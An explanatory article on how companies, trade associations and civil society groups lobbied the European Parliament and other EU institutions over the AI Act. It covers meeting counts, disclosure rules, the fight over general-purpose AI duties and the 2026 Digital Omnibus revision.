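# Industry and civil society lobbying of the European Parliament on the AI Act

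## How Parliament negotiated the AI Act and who met its negotiators

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets duties for the companies that develop AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the member states' governments negotiate and vote, then had to agree on a single text. While they worked on it, technology companies, trade associations, consumer groups and digital rights organisations tried to change the wording. This lobbying left a patchy public record in Parliament and almost none in the Council. Most of what outsiders know about the lobbying in Parliament comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that opposes corporate influence on EU policy and counted lobbying meetings there twice in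 2023.

The Commission based its proposal on risk, with stricter duties for uses of AI that could do more harm. The law bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal data). High-risk systems, in fields such as education, employment, policing, migration and justice, must pass a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before they reach the market. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, from February 2023, cites an estimate that these systems make up 10 to 15 per cent of all AI. Chatbots and deepfakes face lighter transparency duties, and spam filters and video games are covered only by voluntary codes. The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose AI (AI with many uses, such as the models behind ChatGPT); these were added later.

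### The path of the text

Parliament gave the AI Act jointly to its committees on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE). In December 2021, Brando Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, became co-rapporteurs for IMCO and LIBE respectively. Their job was to draft Parliament's position and lead its negotiations. Shadow rapporteurs negotiated with them on behalf of the political groups, including Axel Voss for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, and Svenja Hahn for Renew.

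By the deadline in June 2022, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had tabled thousands of amendments. The negotiators spent the following winter merging these into compromises. The two committees voted on the result in May 2023 and the full Parliament in June. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a common text in closed meetings, known as the trilogue, and reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in the spring of 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package that amends the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), its cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act to cut companies' compliance costs. The AI part of the package revised the Act in 2026.

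Lobbyists can act at each of these stages. Any member may table an amendment, so in 2022 a company or campaigner needed only one sympathetic office to get its wording proposed. Getting that wording into the compromises was harder, because the co-rapporteurs and shadows decided what went into them. In the trilogue, the negotiators work from a four-column table, with one column for each institution's text and a fourth for the draft agreement. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reports that Meta sent member states a 134-page version of this table in which the fourth column held "Meta's suggestion", with reasons, for dozens of articles, which few rights groups have the staff to do.

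Members' staff also do much of the work. One parliamentary assistant told Corporate Europe Observatory that successful lobbyists would rather meet assistants, since "it is the assistants and the political advisors that do the drafting". The same assistant stressed the value of a permanent presence. A company like Microsoft has an office a hundred metres from Parliament and regular meetings there, so it already knows the people when a law such as the AI Act arrives. These claims come from a single anonymous interview, but they matter because the disclosure rules of the time did not cover assistants and political advisors.

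### What members had to disclose

For nearly all of the AI Act negotiation, only some members had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* (Porche, 2025), an analysis for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, lists them as rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs. In mid-2020, Transparency International EU found that about a third of all members had published any meetings, according to Agence Europe's *Only 32% of MEPs reported meetings with lobbies*.

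Even members with a duty to report their meetings did not always do so. Some published their AI meetings only after Corporate Europe Observatory had contacted them for its report. Even then, nobody in the far-right Identity and Democracy group published any, including its shadow rapporteurs, Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison. Corporate Europe Observatory finds it hard to believe that the whole group met nobody, which seems fair. Logs of scheduled meetings also would not normally show contacts at events. In April 2022, for example, Benifei and Voss both appeared at an AI conference that Google sponsored and where a Google vice-president set out the company's position on the Act.

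Parliament tightened the rules in September 2023, after the Qatargate corruption scandal. All members must now declare scheduled meetings with lobbyists and representatives of non-EU countries, and according to Porche the duty extends to their assistants. This has narrowed the gap that the anonymous assistant described but probably not closed it, because Transparency International EU still asks for the duty to cover all of Parliament's staff, and the political groups' advisers also do some of the drafting. The reform came too late to matter much for the AI Act, since it took effect in November 2023, five months after Parliament had voted on its position and a few weeks before the trilogue deal.

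The new rules produced far more data, but its quality is uneven. In the first year of the Parliament elected in 2024, members published over 30,000 meetings, roughly four times as many as in a similar stretch of the previous term. Porche found 88 members who had declared nothing. About half the entries give the lobbyist's name as free text instead of linking to the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of lobbying organisations, so one organisation can appear under several names. "Exchange of views" is among the most common descriptions of a meeting's subject. Members may still meet unregistered lobbyists, informal meetings need no declaration, and penalties can be as mild as a reprimand. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *Enforcement set up by MEPs, for MEPs*, calls the advisory committee that deals with breaches of the code of conduct toothless.

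### Counting the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory based both of its counts on data from Parltrack, which scrapes Parliament's website. For the first count, it used data collected on 16 January 2023, which contained records of 35,287 lobby meetings. The researchers kept a meeting if its title or "related" field mentioned artificial intelligence or a similar phrase in any language, or AIDA, Parliament's special committee on AI. That left 1,012 meetings with 551 lobbyists, fewer than two each on average. The researchers then used public information to sort the lobbyists by type.

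| Type of lobbyist | Meetings | Share of all 1,012 | Share without public bodies and unclassified entries (822) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 391 | 39% | 48% |
| Trade associations | 174 | 17% | 21% |
| Civil society | 130 | 13% | 16% |
| Academia and think tanks | 127 | 13% | 15% |
| Public bodies | 154 | 15% | – |
| Unclassified | 36 | 4% | – |

Google had the most meetings, 28. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft with 14 and Siemens with 12. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, had 11 and Meta had 10. Bosch, Huawei, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and DOT Europe, an association with large technology firms on its board, had nine each. Three civil society groups were in the top ten, which is consistent with campaigners telling Corporate Europe Observatory that they found Parliament more receptive than the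 Council. The ranking slightly overstates these groups' access relative to that of companies, because a company's total excludes meetings held through associations like DOT Europe.

The table shows how much the business share depends on the way meetings are coded. Corporate Europe Observatory's headline figure was 56 per cent, because companies and trade associations had 565 of the 1,012 meetings that members held on AI. That total includes 154 meetings with governments and public agencies and 36 with lobbyists whom the researchers could not classify. Excluding these leaves 822 meetings with business, campaigners and researchers, and raises the business share to 69 per cent. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees them in separate articles could easily mistake the difference for a trend. The category of academia and think tanks is also debatable, because some Brussels think tanks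 take money from technology firms, as Corporate Europe Observatory itself complains.

These counts also cover meetings on AI in general, not just on the Act. AIDA, for example, was writing a broad report on AI policy and had no role in drafting the law. The keyword search can undercount too, because it misses meetings about the Act that members logged under vague titles.

Political groups differed sharply in whom they met. EPP and Renew members held about two-fifths of the seats but accounted for 61 per cent of the meetings with industry and 23 per cent of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left, with less than a sixth of the seats, reported nearly half of the civil society meetings and 13 per cent of the industry ones. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the S&D as more balanced. Part of this difference must reflect habits of disclosure. Even in the current Parliament, where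 all members have to report, EU Matrix's *MEP Stakeholder Outreach Index* puts the average number of declared meetings per member at 157.6 for the Greens, 104.2 for the EPP and 28.6 for the far-right Patriots for Europe. But disclosure habits cannot explain why the EPP and Renew members who did report their meetings had many with industry and few with campaigners.

In the second count, which covers 2023 up to 12 October, Corporate Europe Observatory found 277 meetings on AI. Of these, 185 (67 per cent) were with companies and trade associations, and about one in ten were with civil society. Members held 225 of the 277 before the June vote. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when the co-rapporteurs proposed to treat systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. That month the American Chamber of Commerce had seven meetings with members, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. OpenAI,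 a newcomer among the leading lobbyists, had seven meetings over the whole period.

Business access may well have risen, as Corporate Europe Observatory says, but the move from 56 to 67 per cent is weaker evidence of this than it appears. The description of the second count no longer mentions AIDA, a committee that had finished its work in 2022, as a search term. The business share would also rise if public bodies had fewer meetings, even if companies had no more. The choice of denominator alone moved the first count by 13 points, more than the 11-point gap between the two counts.

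After the June vote, lobbying shifted towards the Commission, which formally only mediates in a trilogue. The Commission's meetings on AI peaked in June and July 2023. Commissioners, their cabinets and other senior officials reported 97 meetings for the year, of which 84 were with business, 12 with civil society and one with academics. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, Parliament was much more open than the Commission to groups other than business.

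Google and Meta did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's questions for its February 2023 report, and Microsoft said it could not accommodate the request.

### Budgets and meetings since 2024

Lobbying budgets have grown since the Act passed. The digital industry's declared annual spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, summarised in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The ten biggest spenders account for €49 million, up from €40 million two years earlier, and Euronews (2025) reports that Amazon added €4.2 million. The organisations declared these figures themselves in the Transparency Register. The figures cover lobbying of all EU institutions on all subjects, so the share spent on the AI Act is unknown.

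Marinescu (2025) reports in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* that, by the same two groups' count, large technology companies had 232 meetings with members of Parliament and 146 with the Commission in the first half of 2025. Whom the companies meet in Parliament is now disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl allege in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) that the European far right and the Trump administration have helped the companies weaken EU digital law. The Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that puts such allegations to the firms concerned, invited replies to the analysis, including the claim that Meta and Google had engaged with far-right politicians. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not reply, and the trade association CCIA declined to comment.

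Reported rises in meetings with far-right members may reflect compulsory reporting rather than a change in companies' behaviour. In January 2023 the far-right group's count of AI meetings was zero because its members published none, so the count could only rise once reporting became compulsory. It is probably still too low, because the Patriots are the third-largest group in Parliament, yet Porche found that they accounted for 4 per cent of published meetings.

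The broadest recent count of meetings comes from the *Financial Times*, which in October 2026 matched the Transparency Register against the meeting records of Parliament and the Commission. The count covers meetings on all subjects since the June 2024 election. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) gives the newspaper's totals as 302 meetings for Google and its subsidiaries, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon, more than any single European company. The environmental groups WWF and Transport & Environment had more, with 431 and 410. Only 22 of Google's meetings concerned the Digital Omnibus. The newspaper calls its figures estimates because it found errors and gaps in the records. It also found about 29,000 meetings between members and organisations that are not in the register.

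It found that, across all subjects, just over 63 per cent of meetings with registered organisations were with companies or business associations. The closest AI figure, from the January 2023 count, is 69 per cent, which excludes public bodies. The periods and institutions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that lobbying on AI was only somewhat more tilted towards business than EU lobbying usually is.

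Access can also come through a member's side jobs. Four watchdog groups wrote to Parliament's president in June 2023 about Voss, the EPP's shadow rapporteur on the AI Act. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *NGOs condemn MEP’s side activities in complaint on conflict-of-interest risk* (2023), they objected to his two paid side jobs with firms interested in his field of work. The jobs brought in up to €6,000 a month, which Voss had disclosed in his declaration of financial interests.

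The dispute over Aura Salla's appointment concerns her declaration on conflicts of interest. Salla ran Meta's EU lobbying from May 2020 to April 2023, a period that covered most of Parliament's work on its AI Act position. She entered Parliament for the EPP in 2024, and in February 2026 became rapporteur on the Digital Omnibus for ITRE, the industry committee. Seven watchdog groups asked the committee to withdraw the appointment. In their letter, published by Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) as *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, they argue that she failed to declare her work for Meta as a potential conflict of interest, which the code of conduct required her to do. They add that she met Meta lobbyists in September 2024 and January 2025. The declaration form, Salla (2026), *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest*, lets members state either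 that they are aware of a conflict or that they are not aware of any.

Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026) reports that Salla denied any bias and pointed to her declarations, which she said she had filed correctly. She said her priority was to make EU rules "clear, workable" and good for competitiveness while protecting people's rights. In The Brussels Times' *Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules*, the Green member Sara Matthieu calls the appointment unacceptable. Yvan Verougstraete of Renew thought Salla's inside knowledge could be an asset but required extra vigilance.

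The case matters less for the AI Act than some of the coverage implied. Salla's file was the data part of the Omnibus, which covers the GDPR, the cookie rules and related laws. The procedure named on her declaration does not list the AI Act among the laws it amends, and the AI changes went through Parliament as a separate proposal. The data part was still under negotiation in autumn 2026, and governments settled their position in the Council only in late October, as Duffy (2026) describes in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*.

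### Comparing texts

A meeting log shows that two people met and, at best, gives the subject. Researchers compare documents to find out whether a lobbyist's views appear in what members say or propose. Campaign groups do this by reading the documents. The privacy organisation noyb analysed over 1,000 amendments to the data part of the Omnibus for its *Ranking*, to see which members wanted less privacy. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared lobby papers with the Commission's proposal, article by article.

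One of their examples shows how much judgement this takes. The Commission wants to let companies refuse a person's request for their own data if that person "abuses" the right for purposes other than data protection. In August 2025 Google asked the German government for a right to refuse where an answer would take "disproportionate effort". Both changes would make refusal easier, but they use different tests, and the German government had itself lobbied for the change the Commission proposed. The two texts show a shared aim, which is weaker evidence than copied wording.

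Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, automated the comparison for the Parliament of 2014 to 2019. They gathered 48,970 position papers from the websites of 2,558 associations and NGOs, along with 51,432 speeches from the plenary, and had a language model condense each text to a few sentences. A second model turned every summary into a vector, a list of 384 numbers that stands for its meaning. For a member *m* and a lobby *l*, the score is the similarity of their best-matching pair of texts:

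*A(m, l)* = the largest value of *v_s · v_d*, over all speeches *s* by *m* and all papers *d* by *l*

Here *v_s* and *v_d* are the two vectors, scaled to length one, so that identical meanings score 1. But a speech for a measure and a paper against it use much the same words, so they can also score high. A speech in favour of the EU–US Privacy Shield, a data transfer deal, and a paper opposing it scored 0.904. A third model therefore checks each pair and discards it if contradiction seems more likely than agreement.

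No list of true links between members and lobbies exists, so Suresh and colleagues tested their method against two stand-ins, who retweeted whom and which meetings members later declared. On the meetings it scored a decent 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But a crude baseline that ignored content and multiplied the number of a member's amendments by the number of a lobby's papers scored 0.72. At the cut-off they chose for their analysis, the method recovered about a third of the retweet links. Overall, technology associations aligned with right-leaning groups and social and environmental associations with the left, which is broadly consistent with the AI meeting counts.

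When the researchers allowed few false matches, texts built from members' amendments predicted meetings better than speeches did, but speeches were better at predicting retweets. The researchers suggest that amendments, which the public seldom reads, may reflect ties that members do not show on Twitter. Even if that explanation is wrong, a study of the thousands of AI Act amendments from 2022 would probably reveal more than a study of the debates.

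Such a study would still face the limits that Suresh and colleagues acknowledge in theirs. A match means that a member and a lobby probably hold similar views on some issue. The lobby may have persuaded the member or sought out someone who already agreed, and the score is the same in both cases. Suresh and colleagues used only lobby papers in English. They also left out individual companies, which rarely publish position papers of their own, so Google and Microsoft could appear in the data only through their associations.

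## Industry pressure on the rules for general-purpose AI

The Commission's 2021 draft tied a system's duties to its intended purpose. That works for a tool that ranks job applicants, but not for a language model that can do this and thousands of other things. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a ranking tool on a model from OpenAI. The tool is high-risk, so someone must check the training data, document the system and test it. Lobbyists and negotiators argued for two years over whether OpenAI should carry any of these duties or they should all fall on the firm that chose the risky use.

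The large developers wanted the Act's duties to fall on the companies that decided how to use their systems. In a July 2022 paper that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Commission, Google argued that general-purpose systems are not high-risk in themselves and could hardly meet the Act's rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency. In an open letter to the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, Microsoft argued that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI, because a developer that does not know what a tool is for cannot comply with rules for high-risk uses. OpenAI likewise argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although others could put it to high-risk uses.

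This argument supports some exemption, but a narrower one than the companies wanted. Nobody can measure how often a hiring tool wrongly rejects women before the tool exists, and most people use general models for harmless things. But the recruitment firm cannot inspect the data on which OpenAI trained its model, let alone correct it. A 2023 Stanford study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that developers rarely disclosed enough about their models' data, computing power and characteristics. A full exemption would therefore have left some duties with firms that could not fulfil them.

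Campaigners wanted binding duties on developers for several reasons. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that companies boasted of their safety measures but refused to accept them as a legal minimum. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, objected that the most advanced models were opaque. It also found it irresponsible that developers warned regulators of great dangers while racing to build more capable systems. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, stressed that a few companies control the resources that everyone else's AI depends on. Sarah Chander of EDRi thought that even the rules Parliament eventually adopted covered too few systems.

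Some duties make sense only for the developer, and others only for the firm that decides how the AI is used. In practice, the negotiators were deciding which duties each would have.

### The 2022 amendments

The Council addressed general-purpose AI first. In November 2021 Slovenia, then its chair, proposed a new Article 52a. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) summarizes the article as meaning that offering a general-purpose system would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. France, the next chair, deleted the article in May 2022. *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), by the think tank Open Future, describes the replacement as a reduced set of duties for general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses.

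Open Future's *IMCO LIBE draft report* notes that Benifei and Tudorache's draft report contained no amendments on general-purpose AI. Other members proposed amendments in June 2022, ranging from full high-risk duties to no duties. The proposal for no duties came from the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a group to the right of the EPP.

| Political group | Amendment | Duties of the company behind a general-purpose system |
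|---|---|---|
| Greens and the Left | 1415, 1424, 1455 | All high-risk duties, because the system's uses are "undetermined or indeterminate" |
| EPP | 1976 | A limited assessment of risk management, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Renew | 404 | Rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and information for whoever adapts the system |
| ECR | 2284 | None, unless the company itself offers the system for a purpose that the Act covers |

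Corporate Europe Observatory correctly observes that Renew's reasoning, which gave each duty to the "right actor" in the supply chain, resembled the technology companies' own. Members are unlikely to have copied the papers described above, because they tabled these amendments by mid-June 2022, and Google's paper dates from July, OpenAI's from September and Microsoft's letter from the autumn. But by mid-June Google had already made its case in public, at the April conference where Benifei and Voss appeared, and its lobbyists may well have made it in private too.

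The source of Renew's wording is better documented. In the recital (explanatory passage) to its 2021 proposal, Slovenia defined general-purpose systems by a list of functions, from image recognition to translation, and added that they should not count as having an intended purpose. The recital is in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). Renew's amendment 404, in Parltrack's *Activities of Nicola BEER related to 2021/0106(COD)*, repeats it almost word for word, and Hahn and her Renew colleagues justified the amendment as following a Council proposal. The ECR's amendment, in Parltrack's *93 Amendments of Adam BIELAN related to 2021/0106(COD)*, has the same article number as Slovenia's, 52a, and the same aim.

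Renew also moved away from Slovenia's text, against industry's wishes. In March 2022 Nicola Beer, a German Renew member, had backed a version that made the original developer responsible only for the accuracy of the information it passed on. By June, Renew had added the duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

A near-verbatim match like this one can show where a sentence came from, but not who first wanted it. Slovenia drafted its text after 18 governments had sent in written comments. In October 2021 Facebook told the Commission that it was in touch with member states and members of Parliament about the Act. Companies may therefore have influenced Renew's amendment indirectly, through governments whose meetings with lobbyists mostly go unrecorded, but these documents contain no evidence that they did.

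Google wrote in July 2022 that compliance would be "difficult or impossible". Two months later, the US government told the Council's Czech chair in an informal paper that compliance would be burdensome, technically difficult and sometimes impossible. These similar arguments are weak evidence that the two coordinated, because they may simply have had the same complaint.

### Lobbying through associations

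Technology companies also lobbied through associations. In September 2022 BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft created in 1988, circulated a letter urging the EU institutions to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. BSA told Corporate Europe Observatory that such AI is mainly used for low-risk purposes, and that the rules would burden developers "large and small". Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, said that large companies had asked some of its members to sign. The alliance advised them not to, reasoning that if the law exempted the developers of general models, the obligations would fall on small firms that build on those models.

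Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations, signed the letter. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The network replied that sponsors have no voting rights, that it forms its positions with its member associations and that the rules would cover many European start-ups too. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a start-up that trains its own models has the same interest as Google here, while one that builds on Google's models has the opposite interest. The letter did little to show members of Parliament which kind of start-up it represented.

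Three S&D members, Christel Schaldemose, René Repasi and Paul Tang, had already complained to Parliament's president about "covert misleading ways" of influencing policymakers. They were suspicious of Allied for Startups, a network called SME Connect and other groups that claimed to represent small firms while taking money from large ones. Their complaint concerned the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so it isn't evidence that these groups lobbied this way on the AI Act. By February 2023 there had been no public follow-up. Voss defended SME Connect as a forum where small firms and large technology companies discuss legislation. He said it takes no positions of its own and sends members no written input.

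### OpenAI's White Paper

The best-documented case of a single company's lobbying is OpenAI's, although the documents come from the Commission, not Parliament. Perrigo (2023) obtained them through freedom of information requests and reported on them in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the law would class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. An official with knowledge of the meeting told Perrigo that the employees described their safety work but did not explain what good regulation would look like. In September OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page White Paper explaining what regulation it wanted. The paper described OpenAI's safeguards, such as a ban on generating images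 of specific individuals and tools to detect AI-made images, and called the company's approach "industry-leading". It asked for freedom to update systems quickly for safety reasons without a long reassessment, and for lighter treatment of some education and employment tools.

OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have made generative systems high-risk if their text or images could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". OpenAI warned that this could inadvertently cover its models. It recommended dropping the amendment and relying on the Act's separate duties to label AI content and tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

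Perrigo reports that the "final text" that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. Chander, who reviewed the White Paper for TIME, concluded, "They got what they asked for." But that text was Parliament's negotiating position, and the law was still months away. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that it had commented on the draft at the time, and that the Act had since "evolved substantially".

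The case for influence on Parliament is weaker than Chander's remark suggests. OpenAI sent the White Paper to the Commission and the Council, and Perrigo does not show that Parliament's negotiators read it. Over the next six months, Parliament moved away from what OpenAI wanted. In February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Parliament had taken a step towards classing generative systems as high-risk if their output appears human-made. In March, the co-rapporteurs proposed the high-risk label for systems that produce complex texts without human oversight, including ChatGPT. If OpenAI's lobbying changed Parliament's text, it more likely did so through meetings with members that spring than through the White Paper.

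### From the high-risk label to Article 28b

The March proposal failed within weeks. Voss objected that it would classify as high-risk many activities "that are not risky at all". Lobbying of members on AI, including by OpenAI, peaked in March.

Outsiders know little about what lobbyists told members, because freedom of information requests cover the Commission's records but not members' own. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, gave Corporate Europe Observatory a rare account. OpenAI showed her what ChatGPT could do, assured her that it did everything it could to make AI safe, and asked for "flexibility". People from Microsoft's ethics team, whom she met in March, wanted voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones. Her group had wanted the high-risk label since 2022, so the lobbying probably did not persuade her. No member who changed position has given a comparable account.

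By May the negotiators had replaced the label with a new Article 28b on foundation models. Developers of these models would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was generated by AI, guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Open Future's *Joint IMCO LIBE report adopted in committee* points out that open-source models would have to meet the same obligations.

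Corporate Europe Observatory considers the retreat from the high-risk label a success for the lobbyists, and OpenAI told TIME that it supported the separate category. But the retreat could also be an ordinary compromise, since the Greens wanted full high-risk duties and the largest group did not. Article 28b also placed binding duties on developers regardless of how their models were used, which was hardly what the companies had asked for and went well beyond Renew's 2022 amendment. ChatGPT had shifted the whole debate towards regulation, and lobbying probably limited how far Parliament went.

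### The trilogue

Developers objected even to these lighter duties. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply, then withdrew the warning. During the trilogue, Google asked governments to regulate only the most capable models, and only when they were deployed for high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to delete references to the independent experts who were to help check the models. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed disclosure of copyrighted training data and the planned reporting on environmental impact. Meta included its proposed wording in a 134-page table that it sent to member states. The US government also sent suggested edits in August, including one that would require the experts to be only "sufficiently" independent.

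By October the negotiators were considering several tiers of duties, with outside audits for a top tier of "very capable" models. The Future Society estimated that the top tier would cover about ten providers. On 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan, Microsoft sent governments an updated paper arguing for rules on the most capable models only. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that Microsoft had inside information, which seems likely, though the paper does not show where the information came from. Google urged the negotiators to reject the top tier.

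Meanwhile, 150 European companies warned in an open letter that Parliament's rules for foundation models would bring disproportionate costs and liability. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, helped initiate the letter. He had become an adviser to the Paris start-up Mistral AI and its main lobbyist. As secretary of state in 2022, he had called for more regulation, even if it meant diverging from the United States.

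Mistral had 22 employees and had existed only since April 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), drawing on research by the French group Observatoire des Multinationales and by LobbyControl, reports that within about two months of the company's founding, its representatives had met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act. It also reports that Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, dined with President Macron. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the president make an announcement based on it the next.

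The German start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's August retreat. In papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications of AI and not models. The German government adopted the same position.

In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The issue was still open when the final trilogue began in December, according to a note from the Council of the European Union (2023). Negotiators reached a deal after about 36 hours of talks.

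The Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models trained with computing power above a set threshold must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that most of Parliament's binding obligations disappeared, including checks on fundamental rights, and that only transparency rules remain for models below the threshold. This is fair for the smaller models but too harsh for the largest ones, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The group's remark in March 2024 that only GPT-4 met the threshold also soon became outdated, since a fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more computing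 power.

The companies got some of what they wanted. The Act lets developers test their own models without outside experts, which was one of Microsoft's main demands. Developers must document energy use but not wider environmental impact, which is also close to what Microsoft requested. But they must still summarize their training data, despite objections from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the duties apply to the model itself, whatever its use.

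Open-source developers also gained. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from the last days of the talks, exempted freely licensed models with public weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from all but a few duties. Parliament's position had given open-source foundation models no such exemption. Meta and Mistral both released models with public weights under free licences.

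### European governments or US companies?

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales", and the order of events supports this. US companies had lobbied against Article 28b since the early summer, yet in October the negotiators were still discussing outside audits. The talks broke down only when the three governments objected. These countries have nearly half of the EU's population, so with one more government they could have blocked the law in the Council, which no company could do.

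France's change of position supports the same conclusion. It proposed duties for general-purpose systems in May 2022 but opposed them in 2023, once it had a promising model developer of its own. The comparison is imperfect because in 2022 France was drafting compromises as chair of the Council, not simply stating a national position.

Some members of Parliament suspected that US companies were partly behind the European campaign. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that lobbying by the US companies had waned towards the end of the talks, when Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green members asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The investment shows a commercial tie after the deal on the Act but does not establish that the companies campaigned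 together before it, and Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules. Still, Mistral and Aleph Alpha were repeating a case that Google and Microsoft had been making since 2022, before Mistral existed. US companies most likely supplied much of the argument that European governments backed with their votes. Parliament lost most of Article 28b, which its members had voted for, in bargaining with the Council.

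### The code of practice and the 2026 revision

The Act left the details of the duties for general-purpose AI models to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the duties either way. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, that report, written with LobbyControl, alleges that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process.

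The third draft of the code, in March 2025, made it optional for developers of the most powerful models to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, objecting that a code could not narrow what Parliament and the Council had agreed in the law. Carme Artigas, who had led the December 2023 talks for the Council, also signed the letter. The final code, from July 2025, partly addressed their objection. Developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but the code names only four risks that every developer must address, including help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of human control over a model. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, and Meta refused.

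The rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, but most of the rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply when the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus that November. Parliament approved the AI part of the package in June 2026. Renew and the far-right groups thought it simplified too little, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

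For general-purpose AI, the revision mainly changed who supervises the companies. According to Mondaq's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments to the AI Act*, the AI Office, a Commission body, becomes the sole supervisor of certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model can therefore have the same supervisor for both.

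## The fight over which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act imposes few or no duties on most AI outside the high-risk category, so the definition of high-risk in Article 6 matters a great deal. AI that works as a safety component in a product such as a medical device or a lift is high-risk if EU product law already requires an outside check of that product. Other systems are high-risk because of how they are used, and Annex III lists those uses in eight areas. Lobbyists and campaigners fought mainly over this list and whether a provider could exempt its own system from it.

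### An exam tool under three texts

According to Perrigo, OpenAI argued in its White Paper of September 2022 that a system that drafts exam questions for people to choose from should not count as high-risk, and neither should one that drafts job descriptions.

The Commission's 2021 draft made every system on its list high-risk. The list included systems for assessing students, which probably covered a tool that writes exam questions, since the questions are part of the assessment. The tool's provider would then have had the same duties as a company selling software that marks the answers.

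Under Parliament's text of June 2023, a listed system was high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk of harm, for example to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that saw no such risk could notify the authorities and give its reasons, and they had three months to object. The provider of a tool that writes exam questions, for instance, could easily argue that a teacher reads the questions and throws out the bad ones.

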